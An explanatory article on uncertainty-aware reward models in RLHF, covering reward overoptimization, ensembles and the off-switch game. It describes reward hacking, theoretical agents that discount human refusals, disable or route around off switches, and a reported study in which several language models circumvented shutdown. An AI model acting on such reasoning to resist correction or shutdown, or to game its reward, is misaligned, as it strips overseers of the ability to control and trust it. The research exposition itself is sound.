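# Uncertainty-Aware Reward Models: Ensembles, Bayesian Methods and What They Add to RLHF

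## Reward models, overoptimization and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a numerical score. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to write responses that score highly. Developers use RLHF because a quality such as helpfulness is hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy for people to recognize when they compare two responses.

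A reward model's score is an estimate learned from a limited number of comparisons, but ordinary RLHF optimizes it as though it were exact. A response that scores 3.1 beats one that scores 3.0 whether the reward model has learned from thousands of similar responses or from none. With enough optimization, the policy will find responses that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. Uncertainty-aware reward models also estimate how wrong each score may be. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of such models, lists two main uses for this estimate: steering the policy away from responses with doubtful scores, and choosing which comparisons to ask people for next.

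### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard RLHF recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs (36 for a ranking of nine) and used them to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Finally, the team trained the policy by reinforcement learning on new prompts. The reward for each answer was the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from the imitation-trained model.

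To turn choices into scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 point means that people choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of

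−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

A pair contributes 0.31 to this loss if the model scores the preferred response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if the model scores it 1 point below.

There are two common ways to put the finished reward model to work. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy as it is: the policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) that raises the expected score in small steps. Because a high score is less trustworthy far from where the policy began, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away:

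r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives response y, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of that log ratio over the current policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far optimization has moved a policy. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If every response a policy now gives is about 2.7 times as probable as it was at the start, the policy has moved 1 nat.

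Best-of-n moves the distribution of responses too, and most papers compute the distance from a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this comes to about 5.9 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although earlier papers had treated it as an equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice among its n samples, which is usually the case for long answers but may not be for one-word answers.

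### Why each prompt has an arbitrary zero

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt therefore changes no predicted preference. More comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, because choosing the better of two answers does not show whether either is good. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write this freedom as a constant C(x) that may differ for every prompt, so r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) fit the data equally well.

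With a single reward model, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does no harm. Best-of-n ranks responses to one prompt, and the constant doesn't change their ranking. It doesn't change the optimal policy in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty either. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), so the constant multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized.

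Comparing the scores of two reward models can be misleading. Suppose one model scores a pair of answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 7 and 6. Both models make the same predictions about people's preferences, but a naive measure of disagreement finds them 5 points apart on each answer. A cautious rule that always takes the lower score would just use the first model's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of (r(x, preferred) + r(x, rejected))² to the training loss, which pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero. Both models in the example would then give scores near 0.5 and −0.5. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all of a model's scores by the same amount to give the contractors' example answers a mean of zero, but this does not solve the problem because the offset between models varies from prompt to prompt.

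### How optimization outruns the score

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI made the first systematic measurement of this effect in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge responses at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

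The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose for a time and then fell. This divergence is called overoptimization, or reward hacking. One prompt in the experiments was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, and the gold score was back up to 0.55. Gold scores fluctuate like this on single prompts, and the smooth decline appears only in averages over many prompts.

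Gao and colleagues fitted those averages with two curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let α and β be constants fitted to each setup (this β has nothing to do with the penalty above). The gold reward is then

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In both curves, α is the initial rate of gain and β governs how quickly the gain turns into loss. This description of α is only loose for reinforcement learning, whose curve is too steep near zero to be right there. The best-of-n curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples and gives a gold reward of 1.25. The reward would return to zero at 25 nats, but that would take some 200 billion samples, so in practice best-of-n runs out of compute long before it undoes all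 its gains. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit. The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

Larger proxy reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α stayed the same at every size while β shrank as the proxy grew, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above roughly 2,000, below which every proxy performed close to chance. Quadrupling the data gave a substantial improvement, but making four passes over the same data gave none. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without raising the gold reward at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

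Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the training examples, a reward model may learn that length is good and keep rewarding it past the point where it helps. Independent noise alone would not cause a fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, the expected gold gain is half the proxy gain, so the expected gold reward still rises whenever the proxy does.

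The experiment is a simulation with old models, and its gold standard was itself a reward model. It therefore measures the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. The same curve shape has appeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted well for methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

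### Doubt that data can remove, and doubt that it cannot

If overoptimization feeds on errors in the score, it would help to know where the errors are likely to be. Researchers divide the uncertainty in two. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that more data could remove. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave different scores to one and the same response. The comparisons had not settled the score, so accidents of training did. (Part of such a spread can come from the arbitrary zeros, which is a reason to fix a common zero before reading disagreement as doubt.)

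Aleatoric uncertainty is disagreement or noise in the judgments themselves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. Collecting a thousand more votes would measure this split more precisely but wouldn't remove it. Such splits are common. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, which would mean each contractor picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time if every pair had been equally hard.

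The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the model can take into account, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) stress in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. If a reward model's input identifies the user, for example, the model could learn to predict disagreements over verbosity. Penalizing responses with uncertain rewards makes sense when the training data contained nothing similar, but when the uncertainty comes from differences in people's tastes, the penalty mostly makes answers blander.

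The benefit of more data also depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small example in which a hidden coin decides the label in one region, but all the training data come from another region, where labels are pure chance. A single label from the first region would show how the coin landed, which even a million more labels from the second could not do. RLHF has a similar, if less extreme, problem when the comparisons come from the early policy but the uncertainty is about the optimized policy's responses. Gao and colleagues' analysis of repeated RLHF also suggests that the source of the data matters. If developers collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model in each of k rounds, the fitted curve predicts an extra gold reward of βd log k, on the untested assumption that α and β stay constant from round to round.

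Some uncertainty remains no matter how many comparisons are collected or where they come from. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who attend to some differences between answers and otherwise fall back on a default. In this setting, any reward function can fit the observed choices exactly, given the right set of defaults. A larger reward model or a Bayesian prior therefore cannot recover what the raters would have chosen on reflection without an added assumption about how attention works or another kind of evidence.

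The experiments repeatedly use two tools to estimate epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same task, usually from different random starting points, whose disagreement serves as the estimate. A posterior is the probability distribution over reward functions, or over one model's weights, given the data. Aleatoric uncertainty requires a different tool, such as a reward model that outputs a variance along with its score, as Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*.

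All of these numbers are proxies for the uncertainty. Young proves that ensemble disagreement can shrink to zero while real uncertainty remains. Young also proves that when networks fit a fixed dataset perfectly, their disagreement reflects leftover randomness from initialization, on a scale set by a training parameter. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) still found ensembles useful in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Only experiments can show how far to trust them.

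### Russell's proposal

A more ambitious case for uncertainty came from outside RLHF. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed three principles for AI: a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from human behavior. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates these principles and formalizes them as an assistance game, in which a human and a machine share the human's reward function but only the human knows it. The machine therefore has an incentive to ask the human questions, observe the human's behavior and, under certain assumptions, let the human switch it off.

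The essay also warns that adding error bars to a score may not be enough to get these benefits. Uncertainty that can never be resolved makes no difference to a decision, because the machine can average over the possible objectives and pursue the average as if it were certain. Uncertainty changes behavior in kind only when further evidence about the objective could still arrive and the machine can take that into account in its choices. A reward model that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and gives the policy a single number may therefore leave the policy with no information about that uncertainty when it acts.

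Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed the theory with Russell, said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2021) that the Bayesian inference of the time could not track uncertainty about objectives well enough for systems powerful enough to be a threat. He urged heavy investment in estimating this uncertainty. Much of the work on reward models since then has tried to do so, usually with the narrower aim of stopping reward hacking.

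Two questions therefore apply to each experiment. The first is how much the uncertainty estimate reduces overoptimization, so that the gold reward keeps rising or at least stops falling. The second is whether the estimate leads the system to leave decisions to people when it could act alone, and to choose actions or questions because they will reveal what people want.

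## The off-switch game: why uncertainty about preferences can produce deference

Russell's claim that an uncertain machine has a reason to accept shutdown rests on a small mathematical model. Almost any fixed goal gives a capable machine a reason to keep running, since, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found that leaving its off switch working can serve a machine's own goal when the machine is unsure what the human wants and treats the human's use of the switch as evidence about that.

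### The game and its solution

The game has a human, an agent and one action that the agent might take. The action is worth U to the human. As in any assistance game, the two share the human's payoff but only the human knows U. The agent has just a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
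- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, for U, or switches the agent off, for 0.

Without the option to wait, the agent would compare the average value of acting, E[U], with 0 and take the larger, so it would get max(E[U], 0). Now suppose that it waits and that the human is rational, which here means only that the human allows the action when U is at least 0 and blocks it otherwise. The payoff is then U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

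E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the agent assigns nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of U.

Take an agent that considers five values of U equally likely:

| Value of U | Act | Switch off | Wait for a rational human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
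| −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |

The agent is 80% sure the action is good, and acting has a positive average value, but waiting is worth four times as much. The whole gain of 1.2 comes from the 20% of cases in which the human prevents a loss of 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a classic theorem of decision theory that free information cannot make a decision worse on average. Here, the information is whether U is positive or negative.

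The gain disappears if the answer doesn't depend on U. Suppose lightning, rather than a human, determines whether the switch trips, and the action goes ahead with probability p regardless of U. Waiting is then worth 0.4p, which is never more than the 0.4 expected from acting immediately.

### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes block good actions and allow bad ones. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of waiting for any belief about U and any pattern of human error. In the simplest case, the human gives the wrong answer with probability e whatever the value of U. The agent then keeps a share 1 − e of the gains and suffers a share e of the loss:

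1.6(1 − e) − 1.2e = 1.6 − 2.8e.

At an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 1.32, compared with 0.4 for acting. Acting becomes better once e exceeds 1.2/2.8, or about 43%.

Acting and waiting have the same result when the human says yes, so acting is better exactly when the agent would still expect the action to do good after the human says no. When e is 10%, a refusal raises the probability of the bad case from 20% to 69% and lowers the action's expected value from 0.4 to about −3.5, so the agent should stop. When e is above the 43% threshold, a refusal is such weak evidence that the expected value stays positive. Most objections to the game describe some way an agent could come to discount a refusal like this.

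The kind of error the human makes also matters. Wängberg and colleagues' formula allows different error rates for good and bad actions. If the human approves everything, waiting is worth exactly 0.4, the same as acting, so the agent neither gains nor loses by asking. If the human catches every bad action but also blocks more than three-quarters of the good ones, waiting is worth less than acting. In this example, then, excessive caution by the human weakens deference more than carelessness does.

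Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a milder model of error, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means a more erratic human. With β = 1, the human wrongly blocks the action worth 1 about 27% of the time but wrongly allows the one worth −6 only about one time in 400. Waiting is then worth 1.42. The assumption that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake is empirical, and it could well be false for decisions that are both important and hard to understand.

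Sometimes an agent should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car can tell quite reliably what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

### How the incentive fades as the agent learns

For an agent whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of waiting over the next best option:

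Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. A correction is any answer that overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to U. The second term is the utility that would be lost to corrections if they came at random.

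With a rational human and a mean of 1, the advantage of waiting is 0.40 when σ is 2, 0.08 when σ is 1 and 0.004 when σ is 0.5. It is zero when the agent is certain. An agent that knows that U is 2 gets 2 by acting and 2(1 − e) by waiting, so it is indifferent if the human never errs and prefers to act if there is any chance of error.

Designers can't solve this by making an agent as uncertain as possible. In a version of the game where the agent sees a noisy estimate of U, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. Extra uncertainty strengthens the agent's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

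### The problem of fully updated deference

An agent that defers because it is uncertain might do better to remove the uncertainty first. If the agent in the five-value example can discover U by studying the human's past choices, it acts in the four good cases, switches itself off in the bad one, and averages 1.6. That equals the value of waiting for a perfect human and is 2.8e more than the value of waiting for a fallible one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, noting that an agent with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of such a source as a third condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a human whose interventions are informative.

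*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the explanation site Arbital, turns this into a general objection. Once an agent has learned all it can about its objective, it has no further reason to defer and will pursue what it has learned. An agent that can foresee this also has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it is still running when it finishes learning. Making human behavior uninformative to the agent doesn't help, because a refusal would then be uninformative too. Uncertainty that no evidence could resolve doesn't help either, for the reason Russell's essay gives.

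The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The agent is unsure about the color, so it asks people. When they answer "red", it fills the universe with red paperclips, because it was uncertain about the color but not about whether to make paperclips.

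The post also prints an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised the objection. Russell replied that an agent could become sure of such a goal only if its prior (its belief before seeing any evidence) gave every better goal a probability of zero. He added that continuing to observe is an action, and that the agent should propose it to the human, as it should any action that isn't certain to be harmless. If the prior left out people's exact preferences but included a close approximation, he argued, an agent that achieved 99.9% of what they wanted would probably still serve them far better than their own efforts.

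Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expected any learning rule people currently know how to write down to end up far from human values. He thought even a perfect rule would produce an agent that is safe to leave in charge, rather than one that accepts correction.

The post concludes that the dispute depends on whether an agent can end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence will correct. If it can't, full updating is harmless, because the agent stops deferring only once it knows what people want. But people want an off switch mainly because they can't be sure that the agent's model is right. The objection therefore holds against using the off-switch game as a safeguard for a badly specified agent, but it gives no reason to think that a well-specified agent would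 do harm.

### Agents with the wrong beliefs

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already constructed small games in which this happens. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the earlier name for assistance games.) In Carey's main example, an unknown parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A risky action has a reward of 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, while a safe action has a reward of 1. The agent has the correct formula 90% of the time, but in the other 10% a programmer has made a sign error and the agent calculates 2 + 52θ.

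The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because 2 and 54 are both better than 1. In 5% of games, the agent is faulty and θ is 1, which results in a loss of 50. Even if all the other games yielded the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6. Adding a shutdown command changes nothing, because the faulty agent calculates that it should ignore the command. It is still uncertain about θ and learns from the human, but no value of θ would make shutdown seem better to it.

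Carey compared this with an agent whose code forces it to obey the shutdown command. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent disobeys, which gives an average payoff of 0.9. This works only if the agent can't avoid the situation where the command applies. When Carey gave the faulty agent a route around the button, the agent took it and the large losses returned.

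These games are consistent with the original theorem, which assumes that the agent has the right beliefs about the human's reward, but they show that this assumption rules out almost everything that could go wrong. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system had serious errors. The theorem also assumes that the agent is trying to maximize the human's utility, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem in its own right.

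### Misleading answers

Even a correct formula for the reward may not be enough to produce deference. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) starts from Russell's example of an assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. If the assistant believes the booking's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, booking is worth 10 and asking is worth 18. Neth then considers an assistant that is more confident the booking is good, with a range of −10 to 90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking only 40.5.

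Asking gains so little here that a small chance of a misleading answer is enough to change the decision. If the user's answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε passes about 1.2%. The user might misspeak, lie or not know what they want, or the assistant might mishear. The threshold was 43% in the five-value example because that agent was much less certain and had much more to lose.

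Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. At an error rate of 2%, a refusal leaves the expected value of the booking at about +2.8, so an assistant that was free to listen and then decide would book even after hearing "no". Information still can't hurt such an assistant, but the assistant doesn't have to follow the human's decision. What it does after a refusal depends on its prior, and a good prior may be as hard to specify as a good reward function, which is the problem the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers.

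Even the link between uncertainty and learning depends on assumptions. The theorem on free information assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Some decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes lead agents to avoid information because it might mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating also takes too much computation in general, so a realistic agent should expect to make some errors when it updates. Neth argues that if an agent expects any such errors, it is rational for it to refuse free information in at least some situations.

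These arguments show that deference isn't guaranteed, but not how often a real agent would refuse to defer. Neth thinks the risk is substantial because misleading signals are common, and adds that a single refusal could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic about the basic mechanism because a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be very bad, especially if people can express how worried they are. An agent that cares about human preferences should respond to that evidence. The hotel example supports both positions. If the user's refusals were clear enough to cut the error rate from 2% to 1%, the expected value of booking after a refusal would drop to about −0.8, and the assistant would comply.

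Experiments on language models provide only indirect evidence here. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The wording of an instruction can therefore change whether a model accepts shutdown, but the experiment doesn't show whether uncertainty about what people want affected the models' behavior.

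### Costly questions and repeated rounds

The original game has only one decision, and asking does not lower the payoff. If each question lowers it by c because it takes the human's time and attention, waiting in the five-value example is worth 1.6 − c, and acting is better once c exceeds 1.2. In Neth's hotel example, c = 0.5 is enough. An assistant that asked permission before picking up every cup would be useless, so a good assistant will sometimes act without asking, which counts as a failure to defer in the original game.

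Repeated decisions create another problem. Suppose the human blocks the first action, but the agent has a second one available with the same five equally likely values. Switching off is worth 0, while staying on and proposing the second action is worth 1.6. An agent that receives a shutdown command would therefore drop the first action but stay on, because it would interpret the command as rejecting only that action. Giving the human a third answer, "don't do that, but stay on", would help. If the human chose shutdown instead, the agent could infer that its later proposals would be unwelcome too. In either case, the agent does not carry out the action that the human blocked.

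### When the agent knows things the human doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, dropped this assumption and kept the human perfectly rational. In their main example, an assistant writes code to delete some files on the user's computer. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

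| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and says no, while a user with version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and says yes. The overall average is 1. The best joint strategy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and wait only when the code is modern, which raises the average to 1.75. If asked about legacy code, a user with version 1.0 would say no even though running it is worth 3, because the user can't see which kind of code the assistant has written. The assistant is therefore right to discount that refusal.

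Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring remains optimal if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, or if it can tell the human everything it has observed. In the example, a user who knew the kind of code could choose correctly in all four cases, and the average payoff would rise to 2. But giving the user only some of the missing information, or adding a limited channel for messages, can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the user knows only the first digit of the version number. When the user knows the full number, the average payoff under the best joint strategy rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant runs one kind of code without asking.

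In these games, avoiding the off switch serves the human as measured by the game's payoffs. Garber and colleagues point out that these payoffs may leave out some of what people care about, so a strategy that is optimal in the game might not be what they want. Their results are especially concerning for advanced AI, because an agent that knows far more than its overseers has the most reason to discount their refusals.

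### Four requirements for carrying the result over

The off-switch game describes an idealized agent. A trained system would need four things to defer for the same reason, and removing any one of them from the five-value example removes the incentive to defer.

The agent's belief must include the true value. If it leaves out the −6 and considers only 3, 2, 2 and 1, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 2(1 − e), so any chance of human error makes acting the better choice. If the true value is −6 and the human refuses, the agent can only conclude that the human has made a mistake. A set of reward models that all overrate the same bad response would leave out the true value in the same way.

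The agent that acts must itself hold the belief. If a separate component stores the five values but passes on only their average, the agent compares 0.4 for acting with 0.4(1 − e) for waiting, and acts. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove a version of this point in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They show that if the human is only boundedly rational, an agent must explicitly model its uncertainty about the human's utility, not just make a single best prediction, to remain under supervision. RLHF separates the reward model from the policy, so it does not automatically meet this requirement. Researchers have built agents that act on such a belief in assistance games, mostly in much simpler settings than open-ended conversation.

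What people do, including any refusal, must change the agent's belief about their preferences. If the agent treats a refusal as noise, waiting is worth no more than it was in the lightning example. In ordinary RLHF, nothing a user does after training changes the score unless developers collect new data and retrain. How developers collect comparisons also matters. Benavoli and colleagues show that people forced to choose between two answers they find incomparable may choose differently another time. This makes them look unreliable to the agent, which weakens its reason to defer to them.

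Finally, the agent needs actions that let people respond, and somebody has to be there to respond. Without the option to wait, the agent in the example can only act, with an expected value of 0.4, or switch itself off, with a value of 0, so it acts however uncertain it is. An uncertainty penalty could push the value of acting below zero, but the agent would then switch itself off without asking anyone. For a language model, waiting would mean asking a question, proposing a plan or handing over the decision, and its training would have to account for what the person does next.

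## Five reward models against a simulated judge

Coste and colleagues were the first to test whether an ensemble of reward models could reduce overoptimization in language models. They kept Gao and colleagues' gold-model design but used public models instead of OpenAI's private ones.

Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, was trained on human preferences, and came from AlpacaFarm, a public test bed for RLHF. After the policy was trained to follow instructions on 10,000 example answers, it wrote two responses to each prompt and the gold model marked the better one, giving 46,000 comparisons. Human raters often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, so Coste and colleagues also made a noisy version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped.

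They then trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. All five started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training data and the initial weights of the layer that outputs the score. The main experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters, and others used 7 million or 1.3 billion. The proxies agreed with the labels on 60% to 75% of held-out pairs.

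Gao and colleagues had already shown that a larger proxy overoptimizes less, but a larger proxy requires a larger pretrained model, and fine-tuning five copies of an existing one takes much less compute. A developer who trained five models couldn't have relied on held-out loss to pick the best one. In the best-of-n tests, the proxy with the worst loss on held-out comparisons didn't overoptimize, while some with better losses did.

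### Three ways to combine five scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the scores r₁, …, r₅ of a response into one reward:

- The mean: (r₁ + … + r₅)/5.
- The worst case: the lowest of the five scores.
- The variance penalty: the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

Here are two invented responses to the same prompt, with λ = 0.5:

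| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| B | 5, 4, 3, 1, −1 | 2.4 | −1 | 4.64 | 0.08 |

Three of the five models would pick B on their own, and so would the mean. The worst case and the variance penalty both pick A, and the penalty would do so for any λ above about 0.09.

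We can't tell from the scores alone which choice is right. B might be worth 5, in which case the cautious rules have rejected a good answer. The reason for caution is how the system found B. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both search for high scores, so when the models disagree about a response found by the search, the high scores are more suspect than they would be for a response picked at random. Averaging protects only partly against this, because one model that badly overrates a response can still raise the mean. The worst-case score never exceeds the true reward as long as at least one model does not overrate the response.

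But the worst-case rule can let a single low score overrule four high ones. Suppose a third response scores 4 with four models and 1 with the fifth. Its lowest score is 1, so the worst-case rule ranks it below A. The variance penalty gives it 3.4 − 0.72 = 2.68, which puts it above A.

The two cautious rules also require the models' scores to have the same zero point for each prompt. The mean doesn't, because an offset in one model shifts the average score of every response to that prompt by the same amount. All three rules still give the policy a single number that doesn't indicate which scores were uncertain.

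### Results for best-of-n

For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which corresponds to about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring the responses took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs.

The ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it, compared with the average result of optimizing each of the five models alone. (The paper's abstract gives the largest gain as 70%.) Neither cautious rule showed overoptimization, but averaging the models' rewards did when the labels were noisy, and its gold score eventually fell.

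Without noise, Coste and colleagues had difficulty producing overoptimization with best-of-n, even at 12,500 samples, so the 30% gain probably comes mostly from ranking responses more accurately rather than from preventing overoptimization.

Percentage gains in reward also depend on where the gold model's zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the gold model preferred the ensemble's choice to a single model's choice on about 58% of prompts, and all three rules came within half a point of one another. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the win rate was 72.3% for the mean and 73.8% for the variance penalty. On this measure, most of the benefit came from having five models, and the more cautious rules added little. But a win rate doesn't measure the size of each win or loss, so it can miss a few very bad choices that pull down the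 average gold score.

### Results for reinforcement learning

Cautious ways of combining the scores mattered more in reinforcement learning, where the policy can keep moving toward outputs that the reward model scores too highly. With the smallest proxies and noisy labels, policies trained on the mean score beat policies trained on single models only 50.8% of the time, no better than chance. Training on the worst-case score raised the win rate to 57.9%, and the variance penalty raised it to 59.0%. With the largest proxies, the mean reached 56.2% and the variance penalty 63.1%.

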